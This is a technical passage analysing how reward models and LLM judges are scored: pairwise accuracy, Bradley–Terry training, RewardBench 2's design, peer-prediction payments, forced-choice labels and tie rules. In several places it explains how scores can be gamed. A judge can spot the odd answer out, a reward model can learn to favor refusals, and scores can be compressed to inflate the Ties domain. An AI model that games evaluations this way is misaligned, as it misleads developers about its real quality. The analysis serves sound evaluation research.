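Conflict can also arise without cycles. Suppose response a is worth 10 with probability .4 and otherwise nothing, while response b is always worth 1. Honest estimates of expected worth are 4 for a and 1 for b. But b wins 60% of the time, so pairwise accuracy rewards a model for putting b first. A program that shows users the top-scoring response would then deliver an average worth of 1 instead of 4. In the earlier example with ratings of 8, 3 and 7, the loss from the same conflict was one rating point. In general the loss has no limit, because raising a's possible worth from 10 to 1,000 leaves its chance of winning at 40%.

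The two orders agree if the difference in worth between the responses is distributed symmetrically around its average, because the response with the higher expected worth is then also more likely to win. They tend to conflict when a response has a small chance of being excellent or disastrous.

Honest beliefs about worth can also produce a cycle even when raters don't disagree. This happens if we add a response c that is worth 2 with probability .6 and does harm, for a worth of −1, with probability .4, independently of a. Then b beats a 60% of the time, a beats c 64% of the time, and c beats b 60% of the time. The expected worths of a, b and c are 4, 1 and 0.8, so a model that reports them honestly ranks a > b > c. On average, this ranking matches only 48% of the pairs, slightly less than the 50% the model would get if it called every pair a tie and received half credit for each. The best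 rankings, a > c > b and b > a > c, match about 55% on average.

### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

Developers rarely train a reward model on pairwise accuracy itself. Bradley–Terry training instead minimizes the sum, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

Raising a response's score lowers this loss on the comparisons the response won and increases the loss on those it lost. If the model can give each response any score, these effects balance when every response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so if raters compare every pair equally often, the trained scores rank the responses by their average win rate against all the others. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, produces the same ranking.

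The Borda order can differ from the Kemeny ranking when raters want different things and the labels don't record who wanted what. Suppose 60% of raters rank a > b > c and 40% rank b > c > a:

| Response | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Bradley–Terry training puts b first and predicts that b beats a about 58% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer a to b. Its ranking, b > a > c, matches 67% of the labels, while the Kemeny ranking, a > b > c, matches 73%. A developer who selects among trained models by pairwise accuracy would therefore favor a model with the Kemeny ranking, even though its training loss is higher.

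The training loss may not be wrong. No rater ranks response b last, while 40% rank response a last. If each step down the ranking lowers a response's value to a rater by the same amount, b is better on average.

Bradley–Terry training can recover the order of expected worth. Suppose raters compare the earlier response a, which is worth 10 with probability .4, with a large pool of responses whose worths are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A response worth w beats a fraction w/10 of the pool, so a response's average win rate is its expected worth divided by 10. That is .4 for a and .1 for b, so training puts a first. But if almost everything in the pool is worth less than 1, b beats nearly all of it and training puts b first. The order of a and b depends on what else the raters saw. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the pool is presumably whatever the model treats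 as similar across prompts, which is hard to inspect.

Even in the favorable case, a response with a reward of 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with a reward of 3 on another, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt.

### Why other training losses don't solve the problem

*The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) shows that no practical loss can find the Kemeny ranking in general. The paper studies a pairwise loss that adds a penalty for every misordered pair, weighted by the strength of the preference. This loss jumps whenever two scores cross, so developers train on a smoother substitute. A substitute is *consistent* if minimizing it always minimizes the pairwise loss too.

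Duchi and colleagues prove that finding the scores with the lowest expected pairwise loss is NP-hard. Most of the substitutes in use are convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum, and computers can minimize such functions quickly. If one of them were consistent, minimizing it would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. That is possible only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

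This obstacle matters only for long lists. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, which a computer can check instantly, while sixteen have about 21 trillion. The paper's second result is more troubling for reward models because it applies to short lists. Common convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can produce the wrong order even when the right one is easy to find. Duchi and colleagues prove this under a *low-noise* condition, which requires that if raters on balance prefer a to b and b to c, their net preference for a over c is at least as large as the other two combined.

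These invented counts meet the condition, since 12 is at least 2 + 10:

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first response | Net wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| b against c | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| a against c | 1,000 | 506 | 12 |

The ranking a > b > c contradicts the fewest labels, 498. Bradley–Terry training instead ranks b first and gives it a 70% chance of beating a, because the thousand near-even comparisons keep a's score close to c's, and b beat c every time. The error comes from the uneven number of comparisons, so collecting equal numbers for each pair would fix it, but wouldn't fix the example with two groups of raters.

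Duchi and colleagues recommend combining many people's comparisons into a fuller description of each query, such as a relevance score for every item, before training. Consistent and practical losses exist for some measures based on relevance scores, including NDCG, which search engines use and which gives more weight to the top of the list. But NDCG divides by the best value attainable on each query, so the order that maximizes it ranks items by their expected relevance after that division. That order can differ from a ranking by expected relevance without the division, much as Byrne found for AUC.

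### Picking the one correct response

RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, mostly avoids these problems with a simpler test. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and a model gets the point if it scores the correct one highest.

If a model gives the four responses probabilities p1 to p4 of being the correct one, ranking response i first scores pi on average. Best-of-four accuracy is therefore proper for the response most likely to be correct. Cycles can't arise, because one of the four probabilities is always the largest or tied for largest. Ranking by probability also maximizes expected pairwise accuracy here, since the number of correct responses is fixed in advance. With probabilities of .4, .3, .2 and .1, the honest ranking has an expected accuracy of 40% on best-of-four and 67% on pairs of one correct and one wrong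 response, compared with 25% and 50% for guessing.

The design does reveal that exactly one response is correct. Malik and colleagues test AI judges both by showing them all four responses together and by having them rate each one separately from 1 to 10, then report whichever method works better. A judge that sees all four can rule out any answer that two of them share. In the paper's sample math problem, about a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, all three wrong responses call the triangle obtuse and only the correct one calls it acute, so a judge can pick the odd one out without doing any geometry. This strategy would work badly in normal use, where an answer that several attempts agree on is usually more likely to be right. Malik and colleagues themselves used majority voting to find candidate answers for the math domain.

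The safety domain has a similar shortcut. Each prompt has one response that declines the request and three that comply, so a model that always prefers refusals would do very well. A reward model can't pick the odd one out, since it scores one response at a time, but it can learn to favor refusals. Best-of-four accuracy is proper for reporting which response is most likely to be correct *in the test*, which can differ from the one most likely to be correct elsewhere.

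### Tied top scores

A judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 often gives several of them the same top mark. If the correct response is among them, Malik and colleagues award 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. A judge's expected score for a tie is therefore the average probability of the tied responses. With the probabilities above, a tie between the top two has an expected score of 0.35, compared with 0.40 for naming the first. A tie never has a higher expected score than naming the most likely response, and the two scores are the same when the tied responses are equally likely. *IRPM* (2026) similarly gives half credit when both responses in a pair get equal scores, and it reduces ties by averaging eight sampled scores per response.

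Other researchers use the same data with stricter rules. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts any tie for first place as wrong, to avoid rewarding judges that can't tell responses apart. Like giving ties no credit on pairs, this rewards a judge that is torn between two responses for picking one at random. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares the correct response with each wrong one, in both orders, and counts a win only if the correct response beats all three. At most one response in a set can beat all the others, so the judge again maximizes its chance of a win by making that the response it considers most likely to be correct.

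The choice of rule probably matters little for most reward models, because they rarely produce ties. In a collection of item-level results on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, only about 2% of rows have fractional scores from ties. The choice could matter much more for a judge with a coarse scale.

### Rewarding small gaps between correct answers

The sixth domain, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as the earlier question about colors of the rainbow. Its score is a weighted combination of two tests. The first checks whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The second checks whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

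Let H be the highest score of a correct answer, L the lowest score of a correct answer and I the highest score of an incorrect one. Taking the gap between correct and wrong answers at its narrowest point, the two conditions are

L > I and L − I > H − L.

H − L can't be negative, so a model that meets the second condition also meets the first. If w is the weight on the first test, a model earns 0, w or 1 on each prompt. Suppose it gives red 5, green 4, blue 3 and the wrong answer brown 1. The gap between the highest and lowest correct answers is 2, and so is the gap between blue and brown, so the model meets only the first condition and earns w. If it lowers red to 3.2 and green to 3.1, the gap among the correct answers shrinks to 0.2 and it earns the full point. Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change what the model earns.

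A model that knows which answers are correct does best by giving them nearly equal scores and leaving a larger gap below them. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) includes this strategy in the short playbook its RewardBench 2 judge starts with, which has an instruction to "keep the scores of correct answers close together" and save larger gaps for separating right from wrong.

The score works less well when a model is uncertain whether an answer is correct. Suppose the model scores red and green at 1, brown at 0, and indigo, which it is uncertain about, at x. If indigo is correct, L is x and H is 1, so the model gets full marks when x is above 1/2. If indigo is wrong, I is x, and the model gets full marks when x is below 1. Any score between 1/2 and 1 therefore guarantees full marks, whether the model gives indigo a 5% or a 95% chance of being correct. A model that honestly scores indigo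 at .05 loses the second part of the score if indigo is correct.

With two doubtful answers, the model has to put one above the other, and it does best to put the likelier one on top. So the Ties score rewards an honest order but not honest distances. (Whether a model's rewards can be read as probabilities is a separate question, which needs a different kind of score.)

The incentive is stronger than one would expect from the number of Ties prompts, because Malik and colleagues average the six domains with equal weight. One Ties prompt therefore counts almost five times as much as one of the 495 prompts in the Focus domain, which tests whether responses stay on topic. Among the leading models in the paper, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scores 96.6 on Focus and 67.4 on Ties, while an LMUnit judge scores 97.0 and 90.6. Matching the judge on Ties would add nearly four points to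 the Skywork model's average. A developer could try to do this by passing the model's scores through a curve that flattens near the top, which would not change the order of the responses and so would not affect the scores in the other five domains.

### Accurate models that teach badly

Malik and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from several standard tests. The average quality of the picks correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. This strongly supports using accuracy to predict how well a reward model chooses among responses, a task where only the top score matters.

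Training a chatbot was a different story. They used 17 reward models to train a chatbot called Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on a set of tests before this training. Four of the results:

| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Chatbot after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
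| Tulu 8B SFT, other settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, very low accuracy | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The most accurate reward model was the best at picking responses but barely improved the chatbot, while a model 23 points less accurate improved it by six points. Very low accuracy clearly hurt results, but above roughly 50 points, higher accuracy made almost no difference. Coming from the same model family as the chatbot and having trained on similar prompts mattered more.

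Another possible reason is that, as Razin and colleagues proved, a chatbot learns slowly from rewards that barely differ between its likely responses, however accurately they rank those responses. They also tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a stand-in for true human preferences. Five ordinary reward models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses. A sixth ranked all of them correctly, because Razin and colleagues made it by moving ArmoRM's rewards closer together without changing their order.

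On a common scale, the sixth model's rewards had a variance of 0.11 on the chatbot's responses, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The true reward rose significantly more slowly when the chatbot was trained with this perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. Even training with ArmoRM itself, which had a variance of 0.26, raised the true reward more slowly at first than training with one of its imperfect imitations.

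Across these reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own responses. The negative correlation is weak evidence, since there were only a handful of models and one was built to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship differs between sets of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy (measured on both the chatbot's responses and others) had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

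High variance is also not enough on its own. In a second experiment, a reward model called RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every chatbot and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but those gains did not carry over to the true reward because the model was inaccurate. Accuracy also matters more in long training, because a chatbot that keeps optimizing an inaccurate reward can start to get worse by the true one.

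Variance also depends on the chatbot. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be the better teacher for one chatbot and the worse teacher for another, because the chatbots tend to give different responses. This may partly explain why the Llama-based model in the table taught the Tulu chatbot so little. No benchmark that scores a reward model on a fixed set of responses can detect the problem. But they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for choosing the best of several responses.

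Low variance isn't always a fault, however. If a chatbot names a correct color almost every time, a reward model with a perfect Ties score gives the chatbot's likely answers nearly equal rewards, so the chatbot learns almost nothing from that prompt. That is the right outcome if the answers are equally good. But if two correct explanations differ in clarity and the benchmark labels both simply as correct, nearly equal rewards hide a difference that the chatbot should learn.

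## Reference labels that come from other raters

A benchmark can check a verdict on a math problem against the known answer. Questions of quality or taste usually have no such answer, so the reference label comes from one or more other people. The benchmark then grades a judge on how well it predicts their labels, and the best prediction can differ from the judge's honest opinion of the responses.

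### How matching others can hide a flaw

Suppose raters mark single answers as "sound" or "flawed", and one answer in five is flawed. Raters notice the flaw in 40% of flawed answers and wrongly see one in 5% of sound answers. A rater who sees a flaw should be 67% sure that the answer is flawed. But the chance that a second rater will also see a flaw is only

2/3 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.05 = 28%.

If raters earn a point for matching each other, this rater does best to say "sound". The incentive is still to name the most likely label, but the target is now another person's label instead of the truth. If the second rater reasons the same way, the two will always agree and neither will ever report a flaw.

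Comparisons are less vulnerable because raters, though they miss most flaws, are equally likely to miss them in either answer. Suppose the same rater sees a flaw in one answer and none in another, and has to say which is better. The second rater has a 26% chance of seeing the same difference, a 7% chance of seeing the opposite one and a 67% chance of seeing no difference. A second rater who sees a difference is almost four times as likely to agree with the first as to disagree, so the first rater gains by reporting what it saw.

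### Paying raters for agreeing on pairs

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) build a payment rule on this observation in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. Their work belongs to *peer prediction*, the study of how to reward honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. Each rater ranks the same items. For every other rater (a *peer*) and every pair of items, the rater earns 1 point if the two rankings agree on the pair and loses 1 point if they disagree. The total is the C − D of plain tau, summed over the peers.

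A rater may know much more than a ranking can express, such as a detailed impression of each response. An honest ranking puts the items in the order of those impressions. The payment rewards it if the raters' information satisfies a condition called *stochastic order consistency*. Let θ be the list of the items' true qualities and x the list of one rater's impressions. The condition is that, whenever θ and x put items i and j in the same order,

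P(x | θ) ≥ P(x with i and j swapped | θ).

Chen and colleagues assume that a rater is at least as likely to form the better of two impressions about the better item as to form the same two impressions the other way round. They also assume that the items are interchangeable in advance, so nobody has a reason to expect one to be better than another before looking at them. Raters may differ in accuracy.

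Two classic models of ranking meet the condition. In the Thurstone model, a rater sees each item's quality plus noise that follows a bell curve. In the Mallows model, a rater sees a noisy version of the true ranking. The probability of seeing a ranking that contradicts the true one on d pairs is proportional to exp(−d/η), where η is the rater's noise level.

Under these assumptions, a peer is more likely to agree than disagree with the rater's impression of any pair i and j. The proof compares two cases that differ only in that the qualities of i and j are swapped. In either case, both raters are more likely to see the pair in its true order, which pushes their impressions toward agreement. The honest ranking is therefore also the Kemeny ranking of the preferences the rater expects from its peers, and those preferences contain no cycles.

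### Why honesty improves the whole range of payments

A report with the highest average payment can still be a poor choice for someone who needs to reach a minimum. Students may care about a letter grade, for example, and crowd workers may need a certain score to be hired again. Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result, *stochastic dominance*. An honest rater is at least as likely as one who misreports to reach any given payment level, and more likely to reach at least one level.

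Consider three responses and one peer. Both raters follow a Mallows model in which each contradicted pair halves a ranking's probability, and all true rankings are equally likely. The rater sees a > b > c. The possible payments are 3, 1, −1 and −3:

| Report | Chance of 3 | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c (honest) | 24% | 62% | 89% |
| b > a > c | 19% | 56% | 86% |
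| c > b > a | 11% | 38% | 76% |

The general proof uses bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by swapping neighboring items. Any false ranking contains two neighbors whose order contradicts what the rater saw. Swapping them changes only the comparison between those two, because every other item stays on the same side of both.

We hold fixed the two impressions that each peer has of this pair and leave open only which item each impression belongs to. Either the corrected order or the wrong order may lead by d peers, and one of these outcomes pays more than the other. Before the swap, the higher payment comes when the peers favor the wrong order, and after the swap it comes when they favor the corrected one. Since the corrected order is at least as likely to lead, the swap makes the higher payment at least as likely as before. Repeated swaps produce the honest ranking, and none of them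 makes the distribution of payments worse.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes the peers are honest. If everyone reports the order in which the responses appear on the screen, they agree on every pair. In the example, that pays 3 every time, while honest raters average 0.50. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each rater. If raters cannot coordinate on the responses' labels, the expected payment is highest when everyone is honest, and it is equally high only when everyone reverses their ranking.

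Shuffling does not remove shared cues that are unrelated to quality. Raters could rank by an author's institution, which is the paper's example, or by a response's length. Human labels for an ordinary benchmark exist before the judge reports, so the raters cannot be colluding with the judge. But the problem could be serious for judges trained to agree with other judges, since two copies of a model may both prefer the longer response whether or not it is better.

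Honest peers can also share a mistake. Suppose a rater finds an error in response A but expects its confident tone to persuade 70% of peers that A is better. The correct verdict, B, then earns an average of −0.40 per peer, while the false one earns 0.40. Stochastic order consistency rules this case out because it requires peers to lean toward the truth. Comparing responses thus removes the problem of rarely noticed flaws, but not that of a shared bias toward one response. A judge trained on many human labels is well placed to learn and predict such biases.

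The assumption that items are interchangeable fails when raters know where the responses came from. Suppose chatbot X gives the better answer on 80% of prompts and raters correctly identify the better answer 70% of the time. A rater who judges Y's answer better should still think there is a 55% chance that a peer prefers X's, so the payment rewards reporting X. Hiding the chatbots' names helps, unless raters recognize the chatbots by their styles.

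Benchmarks rarely have every rater rank every item. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to raters who see different subsets, but they then score each rater against one randomly chosen peer instead of adding up the scores against all peers. To show why, they describe a rater who sees 1 > 2 > 3 and considers reporting 2 > 1 > 3. Alice has ranked only items 1 and 2, and Charlie only 1 and 3, both accurately. Bob has ranked 2 and 3 almost at random. The honest report contradicts both Alice and Charlie under two of the six possible true rankings, but the misreport does so under only one. If the scores are added up, the honest report is therefore more likely to get the worst result. Under either method, raters can't earn points for a pair that no other rater has ranked.

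### Ties that raters may not choose

The theorem does allow ties, but only in groups whose number and size the designer has set. A rater might have to sort ten responses into two good, five middling and three bad ones, or simply name the best K out of M. For two raters who each name K items, the payment is

M × (number of items both named) − K².

If each picks two of four responses, they earn 4 for naming the same two, 0 for sharing one and −4 for sharing none.

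This doesn't settle when a rater who may call a tie should do so. Suppose a rater has one peer and believes there is a 55% chance that the peer will agree that A is better. Reporting A earns 0.10 on average, while a tie always earns 0. Neither report dominates the other, so the choice depends on the rater's goal. A rater who wants the highest average should report A. One who only wants to avoid losing a point should report a tie, because reporting A carries a 45% chance of losing one.

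Giving raters a full point for matching a tie would create another problem. In the example with flawed answers, the second rater had a 67% chance of seeing no difference, so the rater who spotted the flaw would do best to call the answers equal.

### How well the payments work in simulations

Chen and colleagues simulated 25 raters ranking 30 items, with 600 trials each for the Thurstone and Mallows models. They compared honest raters with raters who all ranked at random, and with a single random rater among honest peers. Honest raters were paid more across the whole range, as the theorem predicts.

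The next experiment used real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which are not guaranteed to satisfy the condition. Honest reporting no longer dominated everywhere, but it still earned high payments much more often than random reporting did. Random rankings are easy to beat because they earn 0 on average against any peer. However, honest rankings also generally did better than more plausible misreports, including small changes to the honest ranking.

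Someone who knew which sushi was popular could probably have done better still. If peers are drawn at random from a known population, reporting that population's Kemeny ranking maximizes the expected payment, whatever the rater's own tastes. The payment therefore suits people who don't know how their tastes differ from other people's, but it is less suited to a judge that has learned what most people prefer.

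The payments also fall as the quality of a report falls. To measure this sensitivity, Chen and colleagues made one rater slightly noisier and divided the resulting drop in expected payment by the payment's standard deviation. As the number of items grew, their rule was more sensitive by this measure than six alternatives in the Thurstone model and two in the Mallows model. In the sushi data, they made up to 45 random swaps of adjacent items in one person's ranking, and the average payment fell as the number of swaps increased.

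### Forcing raters to choose one label

People who label data for judges are rarely paid this way. Their labels instead become the standard for grading the judge, usually by counting exact matches. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and warn that exact-match agreement doesn't correct for chance and overstates how well judges can tell good responses from bad ones.

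Collecting labels by *forced choice* creates another problem, because each rater must select one option even if several seem reasonable. Raters can instead give a *response set*, marking every option that could reasonably apply. Someone who thinks a comment is toxic on one reading and harmless on another would mark both "toxic" and "not toxic".

Suppose 30 of 100 comments are arguable in this way, and people who have to choose one label call them "not toxic". Judge 1 labels all 70 clear comments correctly but calls the arguable ones toxic, so it matches 70 of the people's labels. Judge 2 gets ten clear comments wrong but labels the arguable ones as people do, so it matches 90. A website that wants to remove anything arguably toxic would get the right decision from Judge 1 on all 100 comments and from Judge 2 on only 60. Ranking the judges by agreement would still put Judge 2 first, because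 agreement rewards judges for copying how people label arguable comments when they have to choose.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how much this matters on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. The tasks covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Judges selected by the usual forced-choice agreement did up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. (The 34% figure for toxicity came from an earlier version with five judges.)

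A more detailed August 2025 version used eight judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large and Small, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3.3 70B. Guerdan and colleagues asked each judge for both kinds of rating, ten times per item. They used the ratings to decide which texts to filter out, and counted how often each judge's decision matched the one implied by human ratings.

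On the toxicity task, forced-choice agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. But Mistral Small's filtering decisions were the most consistent with the human ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 30% less consistent.

These percentages depend on an assumption about people. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model the response sets. Their main assumption was the chance that someone who chose the negative option would also accept the positive one. If 40% of raters choose "toxic" and 30% of the others would also accept it, the share who find "toxic" reasonable is

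0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 58%.

A filter that removes texts when at least half of raters accept "toxic" would therefore remove this text, even though most raters chose "not toxic". The researchers tried a range of values for this chance, based on what they had measured in the judges. For the fluency of summaries, the judges' values ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, which is good evidence that judges resolve doubtful cases differently. The 30% and 31% figures are weaker evidence, because they show the possible damage if people vary as much as judges do.

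Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters an option for doubtful cases, such as "maybe" or "tie", and telling them exactly when to use it. For an existing dataset, about 100 items with both kinds of rating may be enough to estimate how people resolve doubtful cases. In their experiments, judges chosen with this correction were almost as good as those chosen with full response sets. For pairwise comparisons, the instructions should define a tie as either "equal" or "unsure".

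### Majority votes

Many benchmarks ask several people about each pair and use the majority's choice as the label. The result depends on how many people vote. If voters choose independently and cannot report a tie, the chance that the label is A is:

| Share of raters who prefer A | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 84% |
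| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | almost 100% |

When raters are evenly split on a pair, the vote is equally likely to go either way, but the dataset records an ordinary strict label. Even a judge with a perfect estimate of the raters' preferences will be wrong on half of these pairs, on average. If 200 of 1,000 pairs are evenly split and all the others have a predictable label, its expected accuracy is only 90%.

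When one side has a small lead, adding voters makes the majority label more predictable but doesn't make the preference stronger. A judge that estimates that 55% of people prefer A should give A an 84% chance of winning a majority vote of 101 people. Bradley–Terry training on individual votes would give this pair a reward gap of 0.20, while training on majority labels from 101 voters would give it a gap of about 1.7. A developer who reads the second gap as a measure of how many users prefer A would put the share at about 84% instead of 55%.

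The rule for split votes can even change which verdict is best. On the earlier contested pair, 45% of raters choose A, 10% a tie and 45% B, so acc_eq favors naming either side over reporting a tie. Suppose instead that two people rate the pair, and the benchmark gives it a strict label only if both choose the same side. A and B each have a 20% chance of becoming the label, and a tie has almost 60%. The judge then does best to report a tie, even though neither its opinion of the responses nor its belief about any single rater has changed. That tie means that two people will probably not agree on a winner, rather than that the responses are equally good.

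### Removing contested pairs

Benchmark designers sometimes drop pairs on which raters tie or disagree. This makes sense if the aim is to test whether a judge can identify the better response. Every judge has an expected accuracy of 50% on an evenly split pair, so these pairs don't help identify the better judge. If they make up a fifth of a test, they reduce a true accuracy difference of 2 percentage points on the other pairs to 1.6 points on the whole test.

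But removing pairs on which raters disagree also makes the raters look more united than they are. Suppose a benchmark keeps only pairs on which three raters all agree. A pair that people prefer 90 to 10 has a 73% chance of staying in, compared with 37% for a 70–30 pair and 25% for an evenly split one. If the 70–30 pair stays in, its label has a 93% chance of favoring the more popular response. A judge that correctly gives a 70% chance that a random person would choose that response will look underconfident on this benchmark. Some evenly split pairs will also remain, and their labels will look no different from the others.

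The filter also removes the pairs on which a tie would be most useful. As a result, the test barely distinguishes a judge that reports ties on evenly split pairs from one that picks a side at random. None of the remaining labels is a tie, so selection by accuracy favors versions of a judge that never report one.

Those versions may do badly at comparing two similar systems. Ties were more common in close contests on Chatbot Arena, so a benchmark without ties differs most from actual use in such contests. Developers also need a judge most in close contests, when they are trying to find out whether a new version of a system is better. An evaluator who keeps the individual votes can leave out split pairs when testing whether a judge picks the right side, then use those pairs to test whether it detects disagreement among people.

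## How judges and reward models behave under agreement scores

The derivations so far identify which verdicts earn the most points. These incentives can affect a real system in three ways: an evaluator chooses how to turn a judge's output into a verdict, a developer chooses among finished judges, or a developer trains a judge on agreement itself. Only training changes the judge, so evidence about one of these ways is weak evidence about the others.

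### Reading a verdict out of a judge

A language model that grades a response from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every digit before it prints one. Evaluators usually use the most likely digit as the grade. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares this with the average grade, which weights each digit by its probability. Suppose responses A and B each get an 8 with probability .6, and the remaining .4 is on 9 for A and on 7 for B. The most likely grade is 8 for both, so they tie, but the averages are 8.4 for A and 7.6 for B.

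Four language models took part, and ties earned half a point. The average grade did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the results for two of the models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, when they graded each response separately and without explaining themselves first:

| Judge | Pairs tied on most likely grade | Accuracy, most likely grade | Accuracy, average grade | Average grade's accuracy on the tied pairs |
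|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the ties. For GPT-4o, the average grade scores 0.72 points instead of 0.5 on 17% of the pairs, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4 percentage points. By the same calculation, ties account for 6.7 of the 7.1 percentage points for Llama.

The result therefore depends on the half credit for ties. If a tie earned 0.75 points, the most likely grade would score higher for both models. Squared error gives a tie that credit when A, tie and B stand for probabilities of 1, 1/2 and 0. A tie then always loses 0.25 points and a wrong pick loses 1, so picking a side scores better only above 75% confidence.

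An average can favor the response that is less likely to win, as in the earlier example with ratings of 8, 3 and 7. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the response that would more often get the higher grade if the judge drew both grades at random. This was right 87.8% of the time for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, nearly the same as choosing by average. Whether the judge picks the response with the better average or the one more likely to win seems to matter little on this benchmark.

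Asking the judge to compare two responses directly is a bigger change. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, it cut the GPT-5 judge's ties from 59.8% to 3.9%, but how much the agreement score improves depends on the tie rule. The figures below for no credit and full credit are approximations calculated from the tie rates.

| Treatment of ties | Separate grades | Direct comparison |
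|---|---|---|
| No credit | about 30% | about 78% |
| Half credit | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Left out of the count | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Full credit | about 90% | about 82% |

Direct comparison scores higher unless a tie earns more than about 0.85 points. Its gain when ties earn half credit is somewhat inflated, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs compare an ordinary response with a deliberately unhelpful one.

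The advantage of comparing responses in pairs may not extend to choosing among more than two. The same study had judges choose among four responses and measured how much of the possible improvement over a random pick they achieved. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% with separate grades and 12.3% when it compared all six pairs. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% with separate grades and 68.6% with comparisons. In an analysis of the main data, comparisons did better, with 51.3% against 20.7% for separate grades, but almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons. These samples are too small or too incomplete to establish which method is better for choosing among four responses.

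Evaluators can also break ties by averaging repeated grades. *IRPM* reports that averaging eight grades cut its reward model's ties from 8.2% to 0.47%. With the GPT-5 judge, averaging five grades cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. For most of the broken ties, the averaged grades evidently gave little usable information about which response was best.

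A strict verdict can also hide how weak the judge's preference is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of strong responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair, and on one pair 56% did. The models' own average grades for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so a preference for whichever came first may explain some of the changes. The study had no reference labels, so it can't show whether the usual winner was the better response. But it does show that, on some pairs, a judge that answers "A" in one run may well answer "B" in the next.

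### Ties that match people's doubts and ties that lose a difference

Evaluators' instructions to judges also affect ties. Judges tend to favor answers that display sources, even when the sources add nothing, so evaluators tell judges to ignore citations. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested five increasingly strict prompts on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

The study used two sets of answer pairs for which the meaning of a tie was known. In 100 borderline pairs, both answers were correct and one was slightly more specific. Two annotators, who did not know which answer was which, both preferred the more specific one in only one pair. In 100 moderate-gap pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but one left out a step in its supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs.

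At least one annotator called a tie on 96% of the borderline pairs, and the judges called a tie on 96–100% of them under the two medium-strict prompts. These ties plausibly reflect the same doubt that the annotators had. On the moderate-gap pairs, annotators called a tie on only 9%, but under the second-strictest prompt Claude called a tie on 42% and DeepSeek on 33%. Only about five of each judge's ties were on pairs where annotators had also called a tie. That prompt told the judges to use completeness of support as a tiebreaker, so following instructions doesn't explain these ties.

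The prompt's wording explains the most dramatic result. GPT-5.5's rate of picking the complete answer fell from 100% to 2% under the strictest prompt, which instructed the judge to call a tie if two correct answers differed only in their supporting detail.

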